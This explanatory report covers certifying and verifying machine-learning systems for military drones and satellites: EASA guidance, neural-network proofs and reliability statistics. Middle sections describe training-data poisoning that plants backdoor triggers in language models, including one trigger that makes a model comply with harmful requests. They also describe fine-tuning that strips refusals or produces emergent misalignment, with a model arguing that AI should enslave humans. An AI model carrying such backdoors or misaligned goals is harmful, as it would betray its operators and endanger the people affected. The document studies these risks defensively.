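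The data should also be in realistic proportions, and no image may appear in both the training and test sets. EASA wants the developer to trace every data set back to its source and be able to repeat each processing step. Labels need particular attention, because a network trained on wrong labels will learn the mistake, and testing will not reveal it if the test set has the same wrong labels.

**Training.** The developer records the type of network, the learning algorithm, the performance it expects and the computers it uses. EASA doesn't currently accept systems that go on learning in service, because the model would change after it was checked. The patrol drone therefore has to be retrained and verified again to respond to each new decoy. De Cacqueray and colleagues warn that military updates may come more often than the civil process allows for, and mention learning in service as a possible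 answer. That would help the drone adapt faster but also let an enemy influence what it learns.

To verify the trained model, the developer measures its performance on the unseen test set, then checks that small disturbances such as sensor noise don't change its output much (stability) and that it still performs well in bad conditions (robustness). Mathematical checks can strengthen this verification for some networks. EASA expects the performance evaluation to cover all pairs of parameters in the operational domain. This is more demanding than testing one condition at a time, but it could still miss a failure that occurs only when glare, a fast tumble and close range combine.

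**Verification of the installed model.** The satellite's processor is much smaller than the computers used for training, so engineers may have to compress the network. Suppose its distance estimates were never wrong by more than 4.9 metres in testing, but storing the weights as 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers adds as much as 0.3 metres of error. The error could then reach 5.2 metres, which exceeds the 5-metre limit on which the satellite's safe distance depends. EASA therefore wants the developer to show that the converted network keeps the properties checked earlier, and to repeat the performance tests on the installed version. Thales adds measurements of the longest running time, memory use and power consumption on the final hardware.

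Every owner with its own hardware can carry out this second V, including one running a supplier's sealed model. The routes differ in the first V.

### How settled the standards are

The process is further along for camera networks than for language-model agents. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave generative AI for later. In June, EASA (2026) released its latest guidance, a draft third issue of the concept paper. The draft adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and operations with no human user present. Comments closed on 12 August.

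The American and European industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which will focus at first on supervised learning that stops before the system enters service. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the document as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. An Airbus employee and a Thales employee chair the European working group. They know the engineering well, but their companies will also have to comply with the standard.

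Early use suggests the method makes developers more specific. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applied a framework based on EASA's guidance to a neural network for avoiding mid-air collisions, and defined the operational domain in more detail than earlier work on the same task. This result does not show whether the extra detail catches more faults.

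None of these documents binds the maker of an armed drone. EU law excludes military aircraft from EASA's rules, and each country certifies its own. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization has a machine-learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02. Its handbooks only give guidance, so an agency buying the inspection satellite would have to write the parts it wants into the contract.

### Poisoned training data

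An owner who starts from someone else's model inherits any flaws introduced during its training. The most worrying case is poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. One aim is to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested an assumption from earlier research that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a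 snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a stretch of random tokens. The attack succeeded if the trigger made the finished model produce gibberish.

The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 indicated a successful attack, and the trigger produced rises of over 200.

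A drone that obeyed an enemy would be much worse than one that produced gibberish. In a smaller experiment closer to this case, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, by training it further on a small, specialised data set. Some examples taught it to refuse harmful requests, while the poisoned ones taught it to comply when a trigger followed the request. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and raising the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

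This result means that an owner can't assume size alone protects a model, but it doesn't prove that 250 web pages can take over a military model. Souly and colleagues didn't test models above 13 billion parameters or backdoors that make an agent carry out a complicated plan. They also didn't find out whether backdoors planted early survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, and they describe previous findings on this as inconclusive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

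Training a model from scratch doesn't rule out poisoned data if the text comes from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. But an owner that has the training data can filter it beforehand and search it again when someone discovers a new attack, which an owner with only the weights can't do.

Ordinary tests are bad at finding backdoors because there are too many possible triggers to try. A trigger of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, for example, has about 3 × 10²³ possibilities. Researchers therefore look for traces in the model itself. In February 2026 a Microsoft team described a scanner that extracts fragments of a model's poisoned training data and reconstructs likely triggers from them. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer can't use it if the supplier doesn't give access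 to them. It also works best when the trigger always produces much the same output. A backdoor that made the drone choose a slightly worse route would be harder to catch, and a clean scan doesn't show that a model has no backdoor.

### Fine-tuning can undo safety training

The owner can also damage a model's safety training without any attacker, because fine-tuning changes the weights that hold it. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless.

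In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a lesson. So the damage seems to depend partly on what the examples imply about the model's role, which is hard to judge by reading them one at a time.

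This matters for defence because a ministry would adapt a model to do things a civilian model refuses to do, such as discussing how to attack a radar. Removing one refusal might remove several others. For example, the adapted planner could become more likely to follow instructions hidden in a report. The owner should therefore rerun the whole set of safety tests after each fine-tuning, including tests on subjects the new data don't cover. EASA likewise doesn't let an applicant carry over the original verification to a retrained model. The owner can compare the two versions or return to the original only if it has kept the original weights.

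### What a signed record proves

A provenance record lists the data sets, code and settings used to make a model, along with each later change and who approved it. Developers tie the record to the actual files with a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing one weight out of 400 billion changes the hash. The developer then signs the record with a secret digital key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

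When the drone's maintenance crew receives new weights on a memory stick, they can check the file's hash and signature. If both match and nobody has stolen the signing key, the file is the one the signer approved. A separate check, hardware attestation, covers whether the drone's computer has loaded that file.

The signature does not prove anything about the quality of the contents. If the data set contained 250 poisoned documents, the record will include the fingerprint of that poisoned data set. The signature also does not prove that the listed data and code produced those weights, because the signer could have listed something else. An outsider could confirm that only by repeating the training, which is expensive and may not give identical weights.

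Records are still worth keeping, mostly in case something goes wrong. If a ministry learns that one of its data suppliers was working for an enemy, it can use them to find within minutes every model trained on that supplier's data. EASA asks developers to keep data sets and processing tools under version control for similar reasons. A state that runs a foreign supplier's model could demand the same records by contract, though it would have to take most of them on trust.

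### What independence gains and loses

The owner of an independent model can inspect more of it, and a foreign government has one fewer way to ground the owner's aircraft. But the owner can also lose protection. Large suppliers watch for misuse, block some requests with separate filters, and repair weaknesses that other customers report. A ministry that downloads the weights gets none of these safeguards unless it provides them itself.

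A ministry with its own model may also lose outside testers. Thousands of people try to break a popular commercial model, whereas a secret national model might have ten cleared reviewers. Suppose each tester has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw. If they work independently, 500 testers have a more than 99% chance of finding it, while ten have a less than 10% chance. Real testers copy each other's methods, so the gap is probably smaller, but it won't disappear. The ministry could let outsiders test an unclassified version before it adds its secret data. EASA (2026) suggests that aviation authorities decide early what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. Defence ministries could usefully do the same before they sign a contract.

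A supplier can also refuse certain uses, as Anthropic did in a dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current frontier models weren't reliable enough to power such weapons and that the company couldn't in good conscience agree to the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it wouldn't let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

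Amodei's point about reliability is a factual claim that a ministry could test if it had the model and a realistic operational domain to test it in. Parnell's point is about authority, and it has some force because voters can remove a government but not a company's management. But a government that asks for a limit to be removed while saying it doesn't intend to cross that limit is asking others to rely on its word. An independent model has no supplier who could object, so a European ministry that wants such limits would have to write them into its own requirements and give someone outside the chain of command the power to check them.

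## Proving properties of a neural network

The inspection satellite's safe distance depends on a claim about a neural network, that its distance estimate is never wrong by more than 5 metres. Neural-network verification treats the trained network as one long formula and tries to prove such a claim for every input in a chosen set. If *f* is the network, *X* the set of inputs and *Y* the set of allowed outputs, the claim is:

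*for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.*

A program called a verifier attempts the proof. It can prove the claim, find a counterexample (an input in *X* that gives a forbidden output) or run out of time. A proof covers only the exact weights that were checked, so it no longer applies if engineers later compress the network or radiation flips a bit in them.

### Bounds, lines and cases

Most verifiers work best on networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. Here is a network with two of them, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1:

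*h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)*

*h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)*

*y = h1 + h2*

Suppose the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1. The method that takes the least computation, interval bounds, passes ranges through the network. The difference *x1 − x2* lies between −1 and 1, so *h1* lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of *h2*, so *y ≤ 2*. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the requirement, because the method doesn't account for the inputs the two units share and so includes the impossible case where both equal 1.

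Case splitting restores the connection between *h1* and *h2*. If *x1 ≥ x2*, then *h2* is zero and *y = x1 − x2*, which is at most 1. If *x1 < x2*, then *h1* is zero and *y = x2 − x1*, which is also at most 1. Together, the two cases cover every input and prove that *y ≤ 1*.

Linear relaxation is a compromise between the two. It replaces the bend in each unit with straight lines that enclose it. For a total *z* between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is never above the line (*z* + 1)/2. So *h1* is at most (*x1 − x2* + 1)/2 and *h2* is at most (*x2 − x1* + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the inputs and gives *y ≤ 1* without any splitting.

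The relaxation can't prove some true requirements, such as that *y* never exceeds *x1 + x2*. When both inputs are 0, the real output is 0, but the lines allow 1. Splitting the problem into two cases proves the requirement. If *x1 ≥ x2*, the output is *x1 − x2*, which is no more than *x1 + x2* because *x2* isn't negative. The other case is symmetric.

Splitting can produce too many cases to check. Each unit is either on or off, so *n* units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Ten units have up to 1,024, and 300 units have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Good verifiers therefore start with the lines and split only the units where the bounds are too loose. If the bounds show that a unit's total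 is always positive, that unit needs no split.

### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft computers. Developers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that fit into 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It takes five numbers as input, describing the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot cover every possible encounter.

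Katz and colleagues built a verifier, Reluplex, that extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, repairs the inconsistency, and splits the unit into cases only after five repairs. After splitting about a tenth of the units, Reluplex could often use the bounds on the remaining units to determine which case applied to each. The table gives some of the results.

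| Requirement | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 | 110 hours |
| In a similar situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
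| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

Checking the first requirement took 110 hours and about 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum. The check in the last row found a real fault, an input where the network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain it. The 35 failures in the second row occurred because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The experts decided that this was acceptable, so the attempted proof had revealed an error in the requirement rather than in the networks.

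Reluplex is also vulnerable to rounding errors, which are still a problem in the field, because it uses ordinary computer arithmetic to save time. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew, but they acknowledged that this doesn't fully guarantee a correct answer.

### How far verifiers have come

VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verifiers, still includes the 186 ACAS Xu questions but now allows only 116 seconds for each, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The winner that year, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 questions in the main track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists about 2,700 questions for the same 16 sets of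 problems. If the 2025 total was similar, the winner settled roughly 95%.

That is less impressive than it sounds. A set of problems enters the main track only if at least half of the competing teams vote for it. About 40% of the questions come from one set, which covers sentence classifiers with only 4,000 parameters. The largest network in either year, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, appears in only 18 questions, and some of those concern changes to a single pixel.

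A false proof is much worse than no answer, so a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. In 2025, three of the seven tools gave a total of 62 wrong or unsupported answers when the organisers accepted a counterexample only if it broke the requirement exactly on their own computer. The total rose to 495, from five tools, when they also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. All 433 additional errors were claims of proof. Most came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and doesn't offer real proofs, but 51 came from four other tools. α,β-CROWN had no errors on either count.

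The organisers had allowed the small tolerance because rounding can make the same input break a requirement on one computer and satisfy it on another. But a tolerance also changes the requirement being checked, so two tools can give opposite answers and both be correct. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues stopped using such borderline counterexamples to penalise other tools' proofs. A satellite developer can't resolve the problem with a scoring rule, so the sensible precaution is to prove a slightly stricter limit than the system needs and to account for rounding on the flight computer.

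Verifiers can have ordinary bugs too. The contest includes 60 questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so a tool that reports a proof for any of them must be wrong. Such checks matter more as people write verifiers faster. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in 2026. That is good evidence that it works, but not the kind an aviation authority usually wants for a tool it relies on. It would be better for verifiers, whoever wrote them, to output a proof that a small, separate program can check. Kaulen and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal.

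### From one output to a whole flight

Proving that ACAS Xu advises a strong right turn doesn't prove that the aircraft will miss each other. That also depends on how the aircraft moves, what the network advises a second later, and so on. Reachability analysis follows the controller and the vehicle together:

1. Start with a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds.
2. Bound the commands that the network could give in any of those states.
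3. Use the equations of motion to bound every state the vehicle could pass through before the next command.
4. Check that none of those states is unsafe, then repeat from step 2 with the new set.

Each round adds a little slack, and the next round starts from the enlarged set. Suppose the inspection satellite is somewhere between 1 metre left and 1 metre right of its planned path. Its controller halves the error at every step, so if the offset is *x*, the correction is −*x*/2. After ten steps the real offset is at most about a millimetre. But if the analysis bounds the offset and the correction separately, the same mistake that gave *y ≤ 2* in the small network, it adds a range of −1 to 1 to a range of −0.5 to 0.5 and gets −1.5 to 1.5. Because it repeats this mistake at every step, after ten steps it can only show that the satellite is within 58 metres of its path.

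Better tools keep track of how the network's command depends on the vehicle's state. CROWN-Reach, for example, bounds the command with a formula based on that state and uses the formula in the equations of motion. It also splits the set of starting states into smaller pieces and analyses them in parallel.

The test problems remain small. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between four tools on 12 of them. In one, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's speed while the car in front brakes. The tool must show that the gap stays safe for 5 seconds, or 50 rounds of the steps above, from starting speeds that vary by less than 1%. In another, an aircraft receives advice every second on whether to climb or descend. When the advice is "clear of conflict", the pilot may respond with any of three accelerations, so ten seconds of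 this advice already give 59,049 possible flights.

A proof covers only the system analysed, which may differ from the real one. One of the four tools, immrax, can't yet handle a controller that updates its command at intervals, so it analyses one that reacts continuously. Sasaki and colleagues also give the aircraft's climb rates in feet per second, but they presumably mean feet per minute, since 1,500 feet per second would be supersonic. A proof that used the wrong unit could be valid and still not apply to a real aircraft.

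Engineers can avoid the accumulation of error if they find a set of states that the vehicle never leaves. They then need to prove only that every state in the set is safe, and that one step from any of those states keeps the vehicle in the set. The vehicle then stays safe at every later step, as long as the assumptions hold. Kaulen and colleagues include a group of such problems, in which a second neural network defines the set. The systems in these problems have between two and six state variables, while a spacecraft that moves and rotates freely has twelve, not counting its fuel or another craft's motion.

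### What the camera might see

It is easy to write down ranges for ACAS Xu's five input numbers. But a camera network takes in thousands of pixels, and nobody can write a formula for "every image of a satellite 40 metres away". Researchers usually prove a narrower property called local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular image don't change the network's answer. One set of VNN-COMP problems, about recognising objects from a moving camera, covers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which alter far less of the image than sun glare on the inspector's lens would.

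TaxiNet is a neural network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle to it. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), by Sydney Katz and colleagues, describes a way to cover many more images. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce the image the camera would see from a given position and angle, and joined it to TaxiNet. As Kaulen and colleagues explain, the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its angle, and two values from −0.8 to 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings.

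Removing the pixels let the team use existing reachability tools to prove that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and steers it towards the centre. But the proof holds only for images that the generator can produce. The generator was trained on images from a flight simulator, and it represents all the variation in light and scenery with two numbers. If a puddle or a parked lorry never appeared in the training images, the proof probably doesn't cover it. The team sensibly measured how well the generator's images covered a set of images it should be able to reproduce, but this measurement doesn't prove coverage.

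The inspector could use the same method. Its generator would need inputs for distance, three angles of orientation and the direction of the Sun, and would have to learn mostly from computer-generated images. If the other satellite's owner unfolded a reflective sheet, the generator could no longer produce the real image. The proof would then be no use, and the network's output might not reveal this.

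### Learned controllers in orbit

Two learned controllers have flown, and their developers relied on simulation rather than proof. On 27 May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory tested one on Astrobee, a cube-shaped NASA robot that uses fans to move around inside the International Space Station. The controller, a neural network trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, replaced the robot's usual control of position and orientation. This was the first time reinforcement learning had controlled a free-flying robot in space.

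On 30 October 2025 a team from the University of Würzburg did something similar with a satellite. For their LeLaR project, they trained a network entirely in simulation and uploaded it to InnoCube, a satellite about 30 centimetres long. Within nine minutes, the network turned the satellite to a chosen orientation by changing the speed of its reaction wheels, spinning wheels that make the craft rotate the other way. Later manoeuvres also worked, and the team compared the results with those of the satellite's conventional controller.

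These flights are good evidence that a network trained in simulation can work on a real spacecraft, which many engineers doubted. They are weak evidence about rare failures, because they involved few manoeuvres in fairly benign conditions. Mistakes were also recoverable, since Astrobee is slow and has astronauts nearby, and a small satellite that points the wrong way can usually try again. The inspector might not get another try, because it is only a few dozen metres from another craft.

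A proof for a controller like LeLaR's should be feasible. Attitude controllers read a short list of numbers instead of images, and earlier rounds of the ARCH-COMP contest included simplified versions of both attitude control and docking. Describing the satellite is harder, because a proof would need ranges for the friction in the wheels, the delay before each command takes effect and the errors in the sensors. The LeLaR team reported differences between their simulation and the real satellite's behaviour, and a proof based on that simulation would have contained the same differences.

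### Why language models are out of reach

Nobody has proved anything comparable about a large language model. The obvious obstacle is size. Another is that language models are transformers, which multiply their internal values together as well as adding them up, and this makes straight-line bounds looser. VNN-COMP has a set of problems on transformers that classify images, but these have at most 76,000 parameters. The model planned for EUROPA would have about five million times as many. The designers of the VNN-COMP transformers also used fewer layers and replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify, and the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

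More computing power wouldn't be enough, because the claim to be proved is so hard to write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, and the patrol drone's planner may read much longer reports. Someone would have to define which messages contain a false instruction and which replies count as obeying it. A reply is also a sequence of steps, like a flight, because the model reads each token it has produced before choosing the next one.

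*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that engineers should apply formal proof to the parts of a system where they can state what is correct, and shouldn't make the model itself the trusted core. The paper is a research agenda, not an experiment, but its conclusion fits the contest results well.

The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP are one example of a partial guarantee. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network sorts it into one of two classes, such as whether or not the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The designers rewrote each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting numbers, and used verifiers to try to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. Such a classifier could screen the reports that reach the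 drone. However, the proof doesn't cover the language model's conversion of text into numbers, so an enemy could look for a wording whose numbers fall outside every box.

*BEAVER* (2025), by Suresh and colleagues, analyses the language model directly, but for one prompt at a time. To find how likely the model is to obey a rule, such as never calling the drone's weapon tool, the program explores the tree of possible replies token by token and adds up their probabilities. If complete replies that obey the rule account for 90% of the probability, and branches that have already broken it account for 4%, the remaining 6% is unexplored. The model therefore obeys the rule with a probability of between 90% and 96%. Random sampling can't guarantee such limits. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which the owner of an independent model has but a supplier's customer often doesn't. It works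 only for rules that software can check, and a result for one prompt doesn't carry over to another.

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2025) covers whole conversations, but its guarantees are probabilistic. It samples conversations at random from a defined distribution and calculates a range that very probably contains the model's true rate of catastrophic answers. For the worst model tested, the lower end of that range was as high as 70%. A rate that high is a good reason to reject a model, but a low rate would be less reassuring for the drone, because its enemies don't choose their messages at random.

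## What testing and simulation can establish

When engineers cannot prove that a system has a property, they can run it many times and count the failures. Testing does not require a formula for the neural network, and it includes the real camera, weather and wiring. However, ruling out a rare failure takes many trials.

### The three-over-p rule

Suppose every sortie by the patrol drone has the same probability *p* of a dangerous failure, and no sortie affects the next. The chance of *n* sorties without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, the team needs so many clean sorties that a drone at or above *p* would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

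*(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05*

For small *p*, the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So:

*n ≈ 3/p*

Showing that the drone fails on fewer than one sortie in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 failure-free sorties. A force that flew 50 a day would need more than 16 years. If one sortie fails, the total required rises to about 474,000. Showing that a vehicle meets a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour takes 30 million failure-free hours, or 3,400 years for one vehicle flying day and night.

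*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" here measures how severely the test challenges an unreliable system. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the drone is good enough.

Testing cannot practically confirm very low failure rates. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

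The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to shorten testing. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experimental program, successive fixes cut the failure probability from 98% to less than 0.1% per input. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years. The second is to test faster than real time, which works only for software that acts rarely. They calculated that a system handling one input a day would need about 16 months of testing at a tenth of a second per test. Flight-control software handles at least ten inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time. The drone's authorisation check might make only a few decisions a day, so faster testing could help, provided that the testers know the right answer to every test.

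*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if an observer starts out knowing nothing about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failure, they should give it only a 50% chance of surviving another *t* hours. On that basis, a drone that has flown 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of completing 1,000 more, and a one-in-ten chance of completing 9,000 more.

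Debugging improves reliability slowly. In data from a command-and-control system, nearly 12 times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. A repair can also add a new fault that is worse than the old one, and testers can find out only by running the program for a long time again.

These targets are strict because a fleet flies far more hours than any test programme. Rushby's *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* estimates that all aircraft of one type fly about a billion hours in total over their working lives, compared with perhaps 100,000 hours of testing. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for 100,000 hours without failure has about a one-in-10,000 chance of running for a billion more without one.

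### What other evidence can save

Engineers usually know something about a system's reliability before testing it, such as from proofs about parts of the software, the simplicity of its design or experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference combines this prior confidence with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify so much detail. With conservative Bayesian inference, engineers specify only one or two numbers and assume the worst about everything else.

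Suppose the drone's engineers are 90% sure, before it flies, that its failure probability is at most one in 10 million, a hundred times better than required. The method assumes that the other 10% falls on a failure probability just over the limit of one in 100,000, the possibility that clean flights take longest to rule out. The odds that the drone meets the requirement therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence needs odds of 19 to 1. Clean flights have to improve the odds by a factor of only 2.1, which takes about 75,000 flights.

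| Confidence before the tests | Clean sorties needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 519,000 |
| 50% | 297,000 |
| 90% | 75,000 |
| 95% | None |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. Showing that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death by the 3/*p* rule. It takes 69 million with 90% prior confidence and 476 million with 10%.

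The saving is real, but it depends heavily on the starting belief, as the bottom row of the table shows. An engineer who is 95% sure beforehand needs no tests, so a reviewer should examine the source of that figure at least as carefully as the flight log. Rushby argues that strong prior confidence comes from written requirements, a visible design and close scrutiny of both, and that machine learning offers only training data in their place. For the drone, 90% might be defensible for the small program that checks orders, but it would be very hard to defend for the network that recognises vehicles.

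The calculations also assume that trials are independent. The inspection satellite might take 3,000 photographs during one approach, but the Sun's angle hardly changes between them, so they amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. Ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, a long run of successes eventually lowers it. A plausible reason is that a long run without failures also fits a system that fails in bursts and hasn't yet had its first burst.

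Poor records cause a similar problem. An assessor can't tell from a log that lists only "errors" whether the drone missed a tank or mistook a bus for one. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that claims based on such coarse data can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously. Interventions are also hard to classify. If a car's safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually with a simulation.

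### When old trials stop counting

Every figure so far assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same. The overall failure probability is an average across situations:

*p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …*

Here *w* is how often each situation occurs, and *p₁*, *p₂* and so on are the probabilities of failure in each. Changing only the weights can greatly change the result. ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, had a near-collision in 0.017% of one large set of simulated encounters and in 1.9% of another, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). Its advantage over the older system, TCAS, was 20% in the first set and 54% in the second.

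A drone's overall failure probability depends on how often it meets each condition, which in war is partly up to the enemy. Suppose a drone misidentifies a vehicle on one ordinary sortie in a million, but on one in ten when a certain decoy is present. If the decoy appears on one test sortie in 100,000, the overall failure probability is about two in a million. If the enemy then uses the decoy on half of all sorties, the failure probability for the same drone rises to one in 20.

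A new type of target is a worse problem. If the enemy starts using a vehicle that no test included, 300,000 sorties without a failure give no statistical bound on the failure rate for that vehicle. The team could argue that it resembles vehicles the network already recognises, but that is an engineering argument and needs its own evidence.

Retraining the network changes the system. Evidence from the old version is still useful, but relying on it requires some confidence that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated that, after 69 million clean miles with the old version, an assessor who is 99% sure the new one is no worse needs about 19 million more miles with it, while an assessor who is 80% sure needs about 170 million more, well over twice the original test. The second figure is high partly because the method is conservative and carries over prior confidence in the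 old version only through that 80% belief.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines a vehicle that stays the same while its surroundings change. In its example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in winter replace about 120 in summer, and further winter evidence adds less and less. The example assumes 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter, which is reasonable because summer has fewer dangerous combinations of weather, light and traffic. A defence ministry could rarely justify that assumption, because an enemy who has studied a drone will try to make the conditions it faces more dangerous.

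Spacecraft rarely face an adapting enemy, but they provide very few trials. One clean flight rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure probabilities above 95%. Even 20 clean approaches by the inspection satellite would rule out only those above 14%. A record of successful earlier missions also provides limited evidence. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded eight times out of eight and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is 90%. That figure applies only if the next spacecraft is the same kind of project as the others.

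Ground testing can't cover everything. On earlier planetary missions, autonomous responses to faults were already too varied to test exhaustively, according to *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), and rover navigation has more combinations of settings than anyone can evaluate one by one. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) proposes guardrails that correct the system near a limit instead of ending the test. A short test window then produces more data, especially close to the limits, where data are most valuable. Testers should still log every correction as a failure of the system being corrected, or the guardrail will make that system look better than it is.

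### Getting more from each test

Importance sampling makes rare situations common in the tests and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose severe glare combined with a fast tumble occurs on one satellite approach in 10,000. Ordinary simulation would mostly produce easy approaches. The team instead includes the combination in 5,000 of 10,000 simulated runs. Each of those runs is 5,000 times as common as in reality, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. If 100 of them fail, the estimated contribution to the overall failure probability is:

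*(100 × 1/5,000) / 10,000 = 2 in a million*

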